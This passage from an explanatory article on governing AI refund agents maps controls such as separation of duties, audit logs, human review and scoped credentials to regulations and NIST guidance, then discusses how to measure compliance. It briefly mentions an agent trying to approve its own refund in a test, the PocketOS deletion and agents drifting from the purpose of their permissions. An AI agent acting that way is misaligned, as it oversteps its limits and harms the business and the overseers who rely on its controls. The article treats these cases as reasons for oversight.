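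| Nobody requests and approves the same refund | Established control practice; also in the agencies' voluntary guidance | Separate identities for the agent, the approver and the payment program | The list of permissions, and a test in which the agent tried to approve its own refund and failed |
| Records match payments | US internal control rules, binding on public companies | Daily comparison with the payment provider | Dated lists of differences, with an explanation of each |
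| Changes go live only after testing and approval | DORA, binding on EU financial firms; established practice elsewhere | Fixed model version, numbered prompts | Change requests with test results from before the release |
| Competent people oversee the system | AI Act, binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 | Approval queue, stop command | Named reviewers, their training, and records of cases in which they intervened |
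| Logs last at least six months | AI Act, binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 | Protected audit records | A complete record from the start of the period, retrieved on request |
| People can contest significant automated decisions | GDPR, binding | Handover to an employee | Contested cases, including some that the employee changed |
| People know that they are dealing with AI | AI Act, binding since August 2026 | Chat window, email template | A dated copy of the notice as customers saw it |
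| The agent has only the access that it needs | The agencies' guidance, voluntary | Scoped tokens, caps | Current permissions, and logs of requests that the service refused |

Some of this evidence comes from deliberate tests. If the agent has never tried to approve its own refund, an auditor can't tell from an empty log whether the payment service would have blocked it. Approval records can also be ambiguous. If a reviewer accepted all 5,000 proposals, they may all have been correct, or the reviewer may not have read them. An auditor would learn more from the shop's tests of whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong proposals.

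Many rows use the same records. The financial auditor, the data protection officer and the engineers can all use one refund entry with named fields for the amount, approver, rule version and model version.

### Whether existing controls are enough

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at NIST, argue that most security problems with agents are old ones. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, they list shared passwords, keys that never expire, overly broad access, and approval requests so frequent that people click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit this last habit by sending login prompts until a tired user accepts one. Fisher and Galluzzo want companies to build on existing standards for short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. The six agencies similarly advise companies to manage agent security within the frameworks they already have instead of creating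 a separate discipline.

The incidents partly support this view. For example, a narrower token could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, regardless of what kind of software used it.

Several readers who commented on the NIST post objected that these controls govern what an agent can reach, not whether a permitted action is right. One wrote that every identity and authorisation can be valid while the agent drifts from the purpose they were granted for. Some of these readers sell competing products, but the toaster refund is a good example of the problem, since it passed every check and was still wrong.

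Companies may also use existing standards less than Fisher and Galluzzo's argument suggests. In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, described a gap between the detailed controls that users and agents expect and what companies have put in place. The NCCoE asked in February how agents differ from other software agents and how existing standards might need to change, so it did not consider the matter settled. The six agencies also concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

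Employees also make mistakes within their authority, and accounting has long dealt with these through later checks. The main difference with an agent is how many times it can repeat a mistake before a check. Suppose an employee who handles 20 tickets a day misunderstands a new refund rule. A monthly review would find the error after about 400 tickets. An agent that handles all of the shop's 1,000 weekly tickets would process more than 4,000 before the same review, and could repeat the error on every ticket the rule affects. The check is still to compare refunds with complaints, but it has to happen daily, or continuously for large amounts.

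Authorisation, separation of duties, change control and reconciliation remain the right aims, and a new framework for agents won't make up for neglecting them. But companies need new methods to achieve some of these aims, because existing permissions and traditional approval screens don't by themselves check whether two models make the same mistakes, control changes to prompts and hosted models, or compare a permitted action with the request behind it.

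### How many companies comply

Independent figures on compliance are scarce, and the available evidence is mostly indirect. Fisher and Galluzzo say people commonly give agents their own credentials, but they give no percentage. IAPP describes typical gaps in companies' evidence without counting them. Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests weak oversight among some software practitioners but doesn't measure how many companies meet a legal duty.

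Even a large survey could mislead if it only asked companies whether they had human oversight or kept logs, because a company with an organisation chart and a debugging log could truthfully answer yes to both. A better survey would ask each company to produce the complete record of one randomly chosen action, including the approval and the version of the rules.

A company can do this itself, for example by drawing 25 refunds at random and trying to fill in the evidence for each from its records alone. If all 25 are complete, the share of incomplete records overall could still be as high as about 12%, by the same 3/n rule used for release tests. Since the records have named fields, code can check every refund for missing entries, leaving employees to compare a sample with the original complaints.
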